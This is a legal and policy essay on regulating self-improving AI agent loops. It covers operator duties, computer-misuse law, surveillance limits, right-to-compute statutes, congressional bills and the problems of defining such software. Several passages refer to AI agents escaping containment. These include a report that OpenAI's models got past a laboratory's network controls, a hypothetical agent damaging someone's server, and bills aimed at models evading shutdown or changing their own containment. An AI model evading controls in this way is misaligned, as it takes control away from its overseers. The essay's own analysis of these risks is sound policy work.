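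By July, the administration was considering limits on open-weight models, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Miller (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in a letter opposing broad restrictions. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed late, and Masnick criticised Anthropic for not signing. The signatories have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run open models.

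The administration's position then shifted within days. On 5 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the voluntary testing would leave out open models. On 13 August, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026) described reported plans to include them once they matched the best closed models. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that a White House technology strategy published that month did not mention open weights or open-source software, though the strategy said its lists were not comprehensive.

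The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system and said it was unclear which models it covered.

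Congress has considered both promoting and controlling AI models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes legislation to encourage the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The same month, Senate negotiators wanted Washington to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In early December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

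## The case for regulating the running of self-improving loops instead

A law could leave people free to publish self-modifying agent code and put duties on whoever runs it. Anyone could post, read or copy a scaffold, but whoever started a self-improving loop would have obligations, such as keeping the agent off the internet. This middle position is close to FIRE's view that the law should target conduct. It differs mostly in timing, since FIRE would wait until somebody does wrong, while these duties would apply before any harm.

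A run is in some ways easier to regulate sensibly than a file. It has an operator, a machine, a beginning and an end, and much of the danger depends on the operator's choices, such as which model to connect and which folders to open to it. A ban on publication treats careful and careless users alike, and it stops people who only want to read the code. But supporters of restriction raise the serious objection that regulating only runs gives up the chance to stop code before it spreads. Regulators would have to deal with everyone who holds a copy, and autoresearch had thousands of forks within three weeks.

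### Running a program as conduct

Publishing code has a plausible claim to protection as speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, but running code has a weaker one. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* argues that writing a driverless car's software can be partly expressive, but that the software only performs a function when it steers the car through a city, so laws on operating such cars don't raise a free-speech question. The same reasoning fits a loop that edits and tests itself on a spare computer overnight, since nobody reads most of the versions it tries.

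The article also gives the counterargument that a limit on computing could restrict what artists and writers make, since generative models produce text, images and music. That is a fair objection to a cap on model size, but a weaker one to a rule that agents must run in isolation, because that rule would apply whatever the loop was writing. Similarly, a city may limit the volume of amplified outdoor music only if the limit applies to every genre. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which examines proposals to license models and classify AI research, concludes that the First Amendment may give model algorithms and outputs some protection without ruling out regulation.

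Authors sometimes publish an agent and run it at the same time, for example as a web demo where visitors type in a goal and the agent works on the author's server. A regulator could still treat the two separately by imposing duties on whoever runs the server without restricting the code.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an automatic test starts the run. GitHub and similar platforms can start a program whenever someone changes a repository, to check that the change works. If the tests for a self-modifying agent include a round of self-modification, accepting a stranger's pull request starts a run on the platform's computers without anyone launching it directly. The maintainer who set up the tests should probably be held responsible, since the contributor may not know about them and the platform runs a vast number of such jobs.

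Some package managers, the programs that download and install software, let a package's author include a script that runs during installation. A user who thinks they are only getting a copy may therefore start a process. If the author hid this, it makes more sense to treat the run as the author's act than the user's. In all these cases, a court could ask who decided that the program would start and who could stop it.

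### What computer-crime law already covers

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly punishes what people do to computers. Its central offences are gaining access without authorisation and damaging a machine by sending it harmful code. It also covers trafficking in passwords, but it has no general offence of writing or publishing a hacking tool. To convict a toolmaker, a prosecutor usually has to show that the person knowingly helped with a crime or conspired to commit one.

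In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that copied itself from computer to computer much faster than he expected and crashed many of them. He was convicted in an early case under the Act. Although he had not meant to cause damage, an appeal court upheld the conviction in 1991 because he had meant the worm to enter computers he had no right to use. A hobbyist who expects an agent to stay on one machine has no such intent.

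British law has the same gap. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that a person commits the basic offence of unauthorised access only if they know the access is unauthorised; recklessness is not enough. A more serious offence covers reckless damage to a computer's operation, but the offender must still know that the act was unauthorised. If an agent breaks into a company's server while the agent's owner is asleep, the owner may have committed neither offence. The strongest reason for a separate duty on running self-improving loops is that existing law handles deliberate intrusion well but accidents badly.

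Britain and Germany also punish some people who make or supply tools. Under Section 3A of the British Act, as set out in *Computer misuse offences*, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply a program intending it for use in a computer offence, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in such an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Possession alone is not an offence, according to the Crown Prosecution Service.

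The part about likely use matters most for publishers of dual-use tools, which serve both defenders and attackers. The Act doesn't define "likely". The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider what the program does and whether the supplier thought about who would use it. For example, they can consider whether the supplier sent it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. Mere suspicion that someone will misuse a tool is not enough. Prosecutors should also ask whether the developer made the tool solely for crime, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes and whether many people have installed it.

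These factors would protect OpenClaw, which has many ordinary users. They offer less protection to a new agent that finds security flaws, because its author has posted it openly and can't yet point to any legitimate users. The CyberUp Campaign, which seeks reform of the Act, complained in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (February 2020) that only a change in the law would give security researchers the comfort they need.

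Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares certain computer offences by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. It implements a 2001 European convention on cybercrime, which covers programs designed primarily for crime and exempts authorised testing. While the bill was going through parliament, the chamber representing the German states warned that the offence was very broad. The government had explained it confusingly, first saying that a criminal purpose need not be a program's only purpose, then saying that dual-use tools fell outside the offence altogether.

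The dispute reached Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). One complainant had managed a company that broke into clients' networks at their request to find weaknesses, sometimes using programs from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a Berlin professor who posted tools for students on his homepage, including the network scanner nmap, and knew that a few students misused them. The court declined to hear their complaints because, on its reading, the law did not threaten their work. The developer must have written or modified the program in order to commit the listed crimes, and that intention must be objectively apparent. A program's suitability for crime, even special suitability, is not enough. The court added that security testers may generally obtain and share real malware if the tested system's owner consents.

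On this reading, section 202c would not cover the publisher of a general self-modifying scaffold. It might cover the publisher of a scaffold tuned to break into banks, if the code or its description revealed that aim.

Little evidence suggests that these offences have kept tools out of circulation. Less than two years after the German law took effect, The Register (2009) published a commentator's opinion, not based on measurements, that the law had not reduced the spread of hacker tools in Germany or anywhere else and had left people unsure of their liability.

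In the British convictions that the Crown Prosecution Service summarises, the defendants did much more than publish code. Lewys Martin pleaded guilty under section 3A, but also to attacks on the websites of Kent Police and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. A teenager named Mudd wrote a program for flooding websites with traffic, used it himself and supplied it to paying customers. The program carried out 1.7 million attacks, and he received 21 months' detention on appeal. Both cases had victims and attacks to investigate, but there would be neither if a loop quietly improved itself on its owner's machine.

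### Where a regulator could see a run

A cloud provider can see how much processing power each customer uses, when, and who pays. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that providers report large training runs by foreign customers if the resulting models could help with cyberattacks. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) says the draft did not explain how providers should judge a model's capabilities. The rule would have covered models with at least tens of billions of weights, and it rested partly on a Biden order that Trump revoked.

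Such a threshold would miss most self-improving loops, which train a very small model or none. The provider would have to look at the customer's code to tell one of these loops from any other job. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of the hardware where the provider's own staff can't read it.

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches, raises another difficulty. A company may search customers' data for its own reasons, but courts may treat it as a government agent if it searches mainly to help the government. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse, which American platforms must report if they find them. Courts have held that this duty did not turn Google or Facebook into government agents, because no law made them search. By the same logic, Congress could probably require a provider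 to report a dangerous loop it already knew about, but an order to inspect everyone's code would be much more vulnerable to challenge. A reporting requirement alone would produce few reports, since providers mostly don't look for such loops.

A company that supplies the model is better placed to detect a self-improving loop, because the scaffold's requests often contain the code that the agent is trying to change. The supplier can then limit spending or close the account. But commercial coding agents routinely edit other programs, so the supplier would have to work out that the program being edited was the agent's own scaffold.

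The government could ask suppliers for a list of users whose requests fit that pattern. The Supreme Court made such requests riskier in June 2026 with Chatrie v. United States. Police had identified a man from two hours of phone location data held by Google, and the Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the data was a search, even though he had shared it with the company. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says it is seriously doubtful whether the older rule, that people lose privacy in information they share with others, still applies to digital information.

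The majority also described emails and documents on outside servers as private materials, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. The Court did not decide whether police need a warrant to search a company's records for every user who fits a description. When police sought everyone who had searched for particular terms, Colorado's highest court required a warrant and Pennsylvania's did not. A request for every user whose agent edits itself would raise the same question.

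When someone runs a loop at home on an open-weight model, regulators have no supplier to ask about it. The weights, the scaffold and the test are all on one disk, and the loop can run offline. From outside, a graphics card running it all night looks much like one running a computer game. Police could not get around this with sensors, because the Supreme Court held in Kyllo v. United States (2001) that pointing a heat detector at a house to find lamps for growing marijuana was a search. To enter and seize the computer, police would normally need a warrant based on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime in that place. They would rarely have probable cause without an informant, a boastful post online or damage to somebody else's computer.

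German law is even stricter about secret access to a person's computer. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* (2008), the Bundesverfassungsgericht recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's own computer systems. The state may secretly enter a computer to monitor it only when facts point to a specific danger to life, limb, liberty or a public interest of comparable weight. An unregistered experiment with a coding agent would fall far short of this standard.

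Before something goes wrong, a regulator can therefore supervise the use of rented models fairly well, rented computers less well and home machines hardly at all. This supervision can cover careless hobbyists who rent a model, and they may be the largest group, but someone determined to avoid it can run open weights at home.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have considered laws that would make it harder to impose even a modest duty on running self-improving loops. Montana passed the first in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government actions that restrict the private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes and so infringe rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This resembles strict scrutiny,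 the most demanding test that American courts apply to laws restricting speech. The definition of computational resources covers hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it plainly includes a scaffold and the computer it runs on. "Government actions" include permits, tests and conditions as well as bans.

The law lists four compelling interests, though it allows for others:

- making sure that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy
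- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people from someone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances caused by data centres

Keeping control of an AI agent isn't on the list of interests, so Montana would have to persuade a court that it is equally important and that no milder rule would work. An earlier version of the bill's title mentioned shutdown capabilities for AI-controlled infrastructure, but the enacted law requires only a risk management policy.

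The Act is narrower than its wording suggests. It binds only state and local government, so Congress could still impose duties on a hobbyist in Montana. It protects only use for "lawful purposes", and it is unclear whether a purpose stays lawful once a new statute forbids it. Because the Act is an ordinary statute, a later legislature can also repeal or override it. It is probably most effective against cities, counties and state agencies.

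Supporters see the test as the main benefit. *The Right to Compute* predicts that courts in the other 49 states would mostly defer to the legislature if someone challenged an AI law, much as they do with ordinary economic regulation. The Abundance Institute, which campaigns for lighter technology regulation, wants more states to follow Montana. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault give the example of a family told that its home server or local AI system is too powerful to run without special approval. They consider this an infringement because the state is regulating computing power rather than harmful conduct. They accept targeted safeguards for critical infrastructure, including ways for a human to override the system.

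Few of the campaign's many bills have become law so far. Montana's is the only enacted one that Barkley and Chinault list. According to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*, it is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts conservative legislation for states to copy. An Idaho version failed in committee. The New Hampshire General Court's *Right to Compute Act* (2026) used Montana's test and added a right to privacy, which would matter for searches of home machines. It passed the state House, but the Senate sent it for further study in May and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Ohio's bill left a House committee in amended form on 10 June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025).

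A constitutional version would be much stronger, because a legislature could not undo it with an ordinary vote. In 2025, New Hampshire representatives proposed a constitutional right for individuals to use computational resources, but the state House killed it. Barkley and Chinault argue that once governments start to regulate the technology, a right that seems implicit needs to be stated so that judges and officials have a baseline. Under the free-speech argument in Scientific American, courts would instead find some protection for computing in the existing First Amendment.

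The analogy with speech is strained, though. Constitutions protect speech partly because majorities are tempted to silence unpopular speakers, and owners of graphics cards don't obviously face a similar threat. Critics quoted by Gizmodo expect the laws to benefit large corporations most, by making it harder for states to regulate data centres and AI projects.

### A duty tested on one overnight run

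A simple duty on running self-improving loops might require the operator to notify a regulator, isolate the agent from other systems, and approve each change the agent makes to itself. Suppose a hobbyist has a gaming computer, a compressed open-weight model, and a scaffold that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that solve more programming exercises. If the loop runs from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. and each round takes ten minutes, it will try 48 changes.

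Isolation is the most useful part and is not very hard to set up. The hobbyist can run the loop in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, with no network connection and no access to personal files. The exercises and the scoring program should be read-only, and the timer should run where the agent can't change it. A hobbyist who rents a model would have to allow one outside connection but could add a spending limit. These measures might fail, since OpenAI's models got past a laboratory's network controls before reaching Hugging Face, though a small model on a disconnected machine has far fewer means of getting out.

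Requiring approval for each change would defeat the purpose of an overnight run, because the hobbyist would have to wake up every ten minutes. Requiring approval only when a version scores better would interrupt the run less often, but the loop would still stop at its first improvement and wait for its owner to wake. Autoresearch kept about 20 of 700 changes, and at that rate this loop would otherwise find one or two improvements in the night.

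A better rule would let the loop change itself freely inside the virtual machine and require a person to approve the final version before it gets access to the internet, personal files or anyone's accounts. The hostile messages that worry lispmeister could not reach an isolated agent. However, the hobbyist may approve several hundred changed lines without reading them.

A notice requirement is the hardest part to justify. If every owner of an autoresearch fork had to file a form, the regulator would soon have thousands of them, mostly from careful people. Lu thinks the government can usually require companies to report objective facts about computing, but that demands for subjective judgements are constitutionally riskier. Hobbyists should therefore have to report their hardware, model and network connection, but not whether the system is dangerous. It would make sense to exempt isolated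 runs on a single home computer and require notice only for agents that modify themselves while connected to the internet. In Montana, a state duty limited in this way would also be more likely to count as narrowly tailored.

If the hobbyist ignores the duty, probably nobody will find out. It starts to matter if the agent escapes and damages someone's server. Investigators could then trace the attack, obtain a warrant and find that the loop had been running with full internet access. They would struggle to show under present law that the owner knew of any intrusion, but the new duty would only require them to prove that the owner started a self-improving loop without isolating it.

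Many users wouldn't know they had started a self-improving loop. A user who asks OpenClaw to fix an annoying behavior of its own, then goes to bed, may wake up to find that it has edited its source code, tested the result and tried again.

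## Whether a statute can define self-improving software

Whether that OpenClaw user has started a self-improving loop depends on how the law defines one. If the law puts a duty on people who run loops, or bans publishing the code, people need to be able to tell whether a program meets the definition before they run or post it. Members of Congress have written several definitions, most of them aimed at the largest AI companies, but one of the broadest carries a penalty of up to 20 years in prison.

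### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), on 29 September 2025. The bill defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics, and a system must have all three or be easy to modify so that it does. It must be able to work alone for long stretches towards broad goals, match or exceed human performance in most domains, and potentially "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could plausibly get around human control. An agent built on a small open-weight model might meet the self-modification requirement, but it would not meet the one for human performance.

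This definition mainly guides what a new Department of Energy testing program would study, and very little else in the bill depends on it. The bill's duties fall on developers of "advanced" systems, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers would have to join the program, hand over code, data or weights on request, and comply before deploying anything, which includes releasing a system as open source. The fine for violations is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

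The bill's definition of a developer includes someone who starts a training run, and the duty to hand over information applies even before deployment. MIRI criticised the bill for leaving out training and internal use, but these provisions may make the gap smaller than MIRI thought.

The bill could affect hobbyists, but only through what they do with a model. It defines a developer as anyone who codes, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in commerce. A person who downloads a very large open-weight model, retrains it and posts the result might therefore owe the same duties as the company that built it. Someone who posts only a scaffold probably wouldn't, because scaffolds aren't trained and posting one doesn't give anyone access to a model.

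S. 2938 had not advanced beyond the Senate commerce committee by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn describes a much broader proposal that includes an evaluation program of the same name but is mostly about other matters, such as children's online safety.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, which would permanently ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would also pause work on systems whose training took 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set rules. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological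 weapons, and to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Accounts of the bill differ on self-modification. Stan, relying on the sponsors' summary, calls it a warning sign. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which quotes the bill, reports that it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system showing any one of six listed traits. Reason's article is hostile to the bill, but Casar also described the traits as banned, according to Roll Call. Neither outlet mentions a minimum size. If there is none, the ban could cover a hobbyist whose home agent edits its own code, and the word "possess" could cover someone who had set up the agent but never started it.

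Individuals who violate the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar write in their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

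In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which, according to Reason, mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. These details come from a summary Khanna gave CNBC; Stan (2026) had not seen the bill when writing *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Criminal penalties would apply to employees who disable safeguards and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised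 system.

Two other members of Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, avoid defining self-improvement in their AI Kill Switch Act by using financial thresholds. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing to develop, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if, for example, a model tried to evade shutdown orders or caused ten deaths. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

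No hobbyist comes near those thresholds. But the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says that developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. If that requirement covers downloaded copies, a large company could hardly publish the weights of its best models, since it can't switch off a model on someone else's computer.

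Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan want to measure self-improvement instead of banning it. Under their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would track how well AI systems do AI research. It could also ask companies with testing agreements how much development work their systems complete without human review. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, mentions no penalty or size threshold. The Stop Rogue AI Act is milder. It would produce voluntary guidelines for organisations that deploy agents, according to Common Dreams.

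The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Six programs and three definitions

One way to test a definition is to apply it to programs that already exist:

- **A self-compiling compiler.** A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so developers use the old version to build the new one.
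- **An auto-updater.** A web browser, for example, downloads and installs new versions of itself.
- **Hyperparameter search.** A program trains a model many times with different settings, such as how quickly it learns, and keeps the best.
- **A skill-writing assistant.** An agent such as OpenClaw writes a small program for a new task and stores it for reuse.
- **Autoresearch.** A coding agent edits the training code of a small model and keeps the changes that help.
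- **The Darwin Gödel Machine.** Coding agents rewrite their own scaffold, and the system tests the results.

A law on self-improving AI should cover the Darwin Gödel Machine. Autoresearch is debatable because its agent improves a different model, but it runs an unattended self-improving loop, so suppose lawmakers want to include it. They would presumably want to exclude the other four. Compilers, updaters and hyperparameter search are routine, and an assistant that adds a skill without checking whether the skill makes it better isn't running a self-improving loop.

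The table uses the central phrase from each of three bills and leaves out their size thresholds. "Own functions" refers to the capacity to independently modify or enhance one's own functions, from S. 2938. "AI research" refers to the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, one of the traits in the Sanders-Casar bill. "Self-improving model" refers to a model that recursively improves itself, from the summary of Khanna's bill.

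| Program | Own functions | AI research | Self-improving model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-compiling compiler | Not covered: a programmer writes each change | Not covered | Not covered |
| Auto-updater | Wrongly covered, if read literally | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hyperparameter search | Not covered: it tunes another program | Wrongly covered | Not covered |
| Skill-writing assistant | Wrongly covered | Wrongly covered if its model can do AI research | Not covered: the model stays the same |
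| Autoresearch | Missed: the agent edits another program | Covered | Missed: the agent's own model stays the same |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Covered | Covered: it automates the design of coding agents | Missed, if read literally: the weights never change |

The "self-improving model" wording misses both programs it should cover, though it never covers one by mistake. A court might interpret "model" broadly enough to include the scaffold, but in criminal cases American courts tend to resolve serious doubt about a statute's meaning in the defendant's favour.

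The "AI research" wording classifies both autoresearch and the Darwin Gödel Machine correctly, but it also covers hyperparameter search, an ordinary part of machine learning. Requiring the program itself to be AI would exclude the auto-updater, but not always hyperparameter search. Some search programs build a statistical model of past results to choose the next setting, which arguably fits the definition of AI in S. 2938. The "AI research" wording would also cover any general assistant once its user connected it to a strong enough model.

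### Form, capability, purpose and effect

The simplest definition describes the form of the code, for example a program that writes to its own source files. An author can check whether a program fits this definition before publishing it, but the rule is easy to avoid. Two programs could edit each other, or a program could save its improved version as a new file, start it and quit. A strict rule about form might miss the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents produce modified copies of themselves and leave the originals unchanged in the archive.

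A definition based on capability is harder to avoid by rearranging files, and it is closer to what people fear. But much of the capability comes from the model, which a scaffold's author usually doesn't supply, so a file that was lawful when published could fall under the ban a year later because a better model is available. The capability is also too common to be a good test, since any agent that can write files and run commands can probably change its own code if it can access the files.

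Capability definitions can become very broad. Representative Brad Sherman's proposal in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* is a poor model for a workable definition because it would cover an AI process that "may possess" indicators of self-awareness, including the capacity to keep and use an internal model of itself. OpenClaw might meet that definition because it has information about its own source code and documentation.

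A statute could instead define the software by its author's purpose, as German law does for hacking tools. This approach protects general-purpose tools, but it favors authors who describe their work vaguely. One developer's README could call a loop "recursive self-improvement" while another's calls the same loop "automated code maintenance". Purpose is also a poor guide to danger. Steinberger had not really planned for OpenClaw to modify itself, while the Darwin Gödel Machine and Mendel Gödel Machine papers openly sought self-improvement and ran their agents in sandboxes.

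A statute could define self-improving software by its measured effect, for example as any loop that raises an agent's score on a standard test by more than ten percentage points. This seems more objective, but nobody knows the effect until after a run, which is too late for a ban on publication. The result also depends on the model and the test. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine would exceed that threshold with one model but not with two others. An operator could also avoid the law by not running the official test. Measured effect is better suited to reporting by large companies, which is roughly how Whitesides and Harrigan would use it.

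A narrower definition could combine several of these features, such as a process in which a language model rewrites the code, tools or training of an AI system, tests the result and automatically keeps the better version, without a person approving each change. This would cover autoresearch and the Darwin Gödel Machine but not the other four programs.

The definition would still work badly as the basis for a ban on publication. An author could leave out the testing step and let users ask a coding agent to write it. The definition would also miss a finished scaffold that no longer changes. It would work better as the basis for a duty on operators, because the model, the scaffold and the test must all be present when someone runs the loop.

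### Rice's theorem

Even with a good definition, someone must still determine which programs meet it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

The reason is easiest to see with an example. Suppose someone invents a perfect checker for programs that will ever rewrite themselves:

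1. Take any program that doesn't rewrite itself, such as one that searches for a number with some rare property. Call it P.
2. Write a new program that runs P and then, if P ever finishes, rewrites itself.
3. Give the new program to the checker. If the checker answers "yes", P must eventually finish. If it answers "no", P will run forever.
4. The checker can therefore tell whether any such program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

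Rice's theorem applies only to the results a program computes. Self-rewriting is partly a matter of how the program computes them, but the argument above covers it directly.

A law on self-improving software is still possible despite the theorem, which only rules out a method that is always right about every program. An expert can still read autoresearch and see exactly what the agent is told to edit, and a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can still be useful. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that no program can perfectly detect every computer virus, but people still use antivirus software and courts still convict people who spread viruses.

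Courts also mostly deal with past events. After a loop has run, its logs and saved versions may show what it did, so nobody has to predict its behavior. A law can also avoid prediction before a run by requiring a precaution that an inspector can check. For example, an inspector can determine whether a virtual machine has a network connection much more easily than what the agent inside it will eventually do.

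Rice's theorem would matter most for a law that required a flawless automatic filter on every upload. Any automatic filter would have to block some harmless programs, let through some forbidden ones, or leave some undecided. Agent code is also hard to classify in practice, because what the agent does depends on the model the user connects, the instructions the user types and some randomness in the model's answers, none of which has to be in the repository.

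### When a definition is too vague

American courts can strike down a law as void for vagueness under the constitutional guarantee of due process. A law is too vague if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it is so loosely worded that police and prosecutors can enforce it as they like. Courts are stricter when the penalty is criminal or the law affects speech. A clear law may still forbid too much speech, which is a separate defect called overbreadth.

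A law is not vague just because violations are hard to prove. In United States v. Williams (2008), the Supreme Court distinguished doubt about whether a fact is true from doubt about which fact the law requires. Rice's theorem creates the first kind of doubt. The question of whether a program will rewrite itself is clear, but the answer may be hard to establish.

The Sanders-Casar bill has the more serious problem because its definition may be open-ended. According to Reason, it defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, then lists six such characteristics. If the six are only examples, prosecutors could add others, and a hobbyist would have to guess which features of today's software might lead to a technology that nobody has fully described.

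In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it required a similar guess. The provision covered earlier crimes that presented a "serious potential risk" of injury, and judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how risky it was. The Court did not object to laws under which a jury judges the risk of what a defendant actually did. A rule about dangerous runs of the software would therefore be legally safer than one about characteristics that could someday lead to danger.

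If the list of six traits is complete, the bill is much clearer, though still partly vague. One listed trait is the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Whether that counts as "greatly" is arguable. The capacity to "automate" AI research, which the same phrase covers, is easier to apply. Reason points out that the sponsors themselves have said today's models can do this. That makes the bill less vague, but it also means the ban would apply to the leading companies' existing products.

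S. 2938 contains even looser language. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its programming or instructions, which could describe an ordinary mistake. But the definition only determines what the testing program looks for. Nobody pays a fine because a system had such a scenario, so the vagueness does little harm.

#### Adding a knowledge requirement

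Requiring proof that the defendant acted knowingly can keep some unclear laws from being struck down as vague, as the Supreme Court recognised in Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982). It also protects people who make innocent mistakes. In Staples v. United States (1994), the Court held that to convict a man of having an unregistered machine gun, prosecutors had to prove he knew his rifle could fire automatically. On the same principle, the OpenClaw user who went to bed would be guilty only if they knew that the agent could edit and test its own code.

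Requiring that a person act knowingly doesn't help if it's unclear what they must know. No one can know that a feature "could lead to" superintelligence while experts disagree about it. The requirement also doesn't narrow a law that covers something everyone in the field does knowingly. Tennessee passed a bill in April 2026 that, as introduced, made it a felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB1493*. That ban is easy to understand, but the introduced version also covered knowingly training AI to simulate a human being, including in voice or mannerisms, which many chatbot developers do on purpose.

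The Sanders-Casar penalties also cover recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Liu's team warned against using evolved agents outside controlled settings. A hobbyist who read that warning and then ran one with full internet access might well be reckless. Someone who never read it would have a better defence, so a recklessness standard gives careless users some reason not to read the documentation.

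#### Setting a size threshold

A threshold such as 10²⁶ training operations removes most of the vagueness, because developers can estimate their total from the number of chips and the length of the training run. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same number and counts later fine-tuning toward it. But a threshold based on training leaves out nearly everything hobbyists do with self-modifying agent code.

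An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. A five-minute autoresearch run on one therefore uses at most 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, and a night of 100 runs uses at most 3 × 10¹⁹. That is less than a three-millionth of the threshold in S. 2938, which the same chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach.

The model in the Mendel Gödel Machine experiment, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is probably far below the threshold too. It uses about 3 billion of its weights at a time, as the "A3B" in its name indicates. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token, or fragment of text. To reach 10²⁶ operations, the developer would have needed about 5,600 trillion tokens, while large training sets contain tens of trillions. Reaching even the Sanders-Casar pause's threshold of 10²⁵ would have required about 560 trillion.

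Fixed thresholds also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but the definition would take effect only after a joint resolution became law.

A threshold low enough to cover hobbyists would also cover unrelated work. A limit of 10¹⁹ operations would include a night of autoresearch, but also anyone who trained a model of any kind for just over a day on a gaming card capable of 10¹⁴ operations a second.

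## Whether agent code counts as speech under the First Amendment

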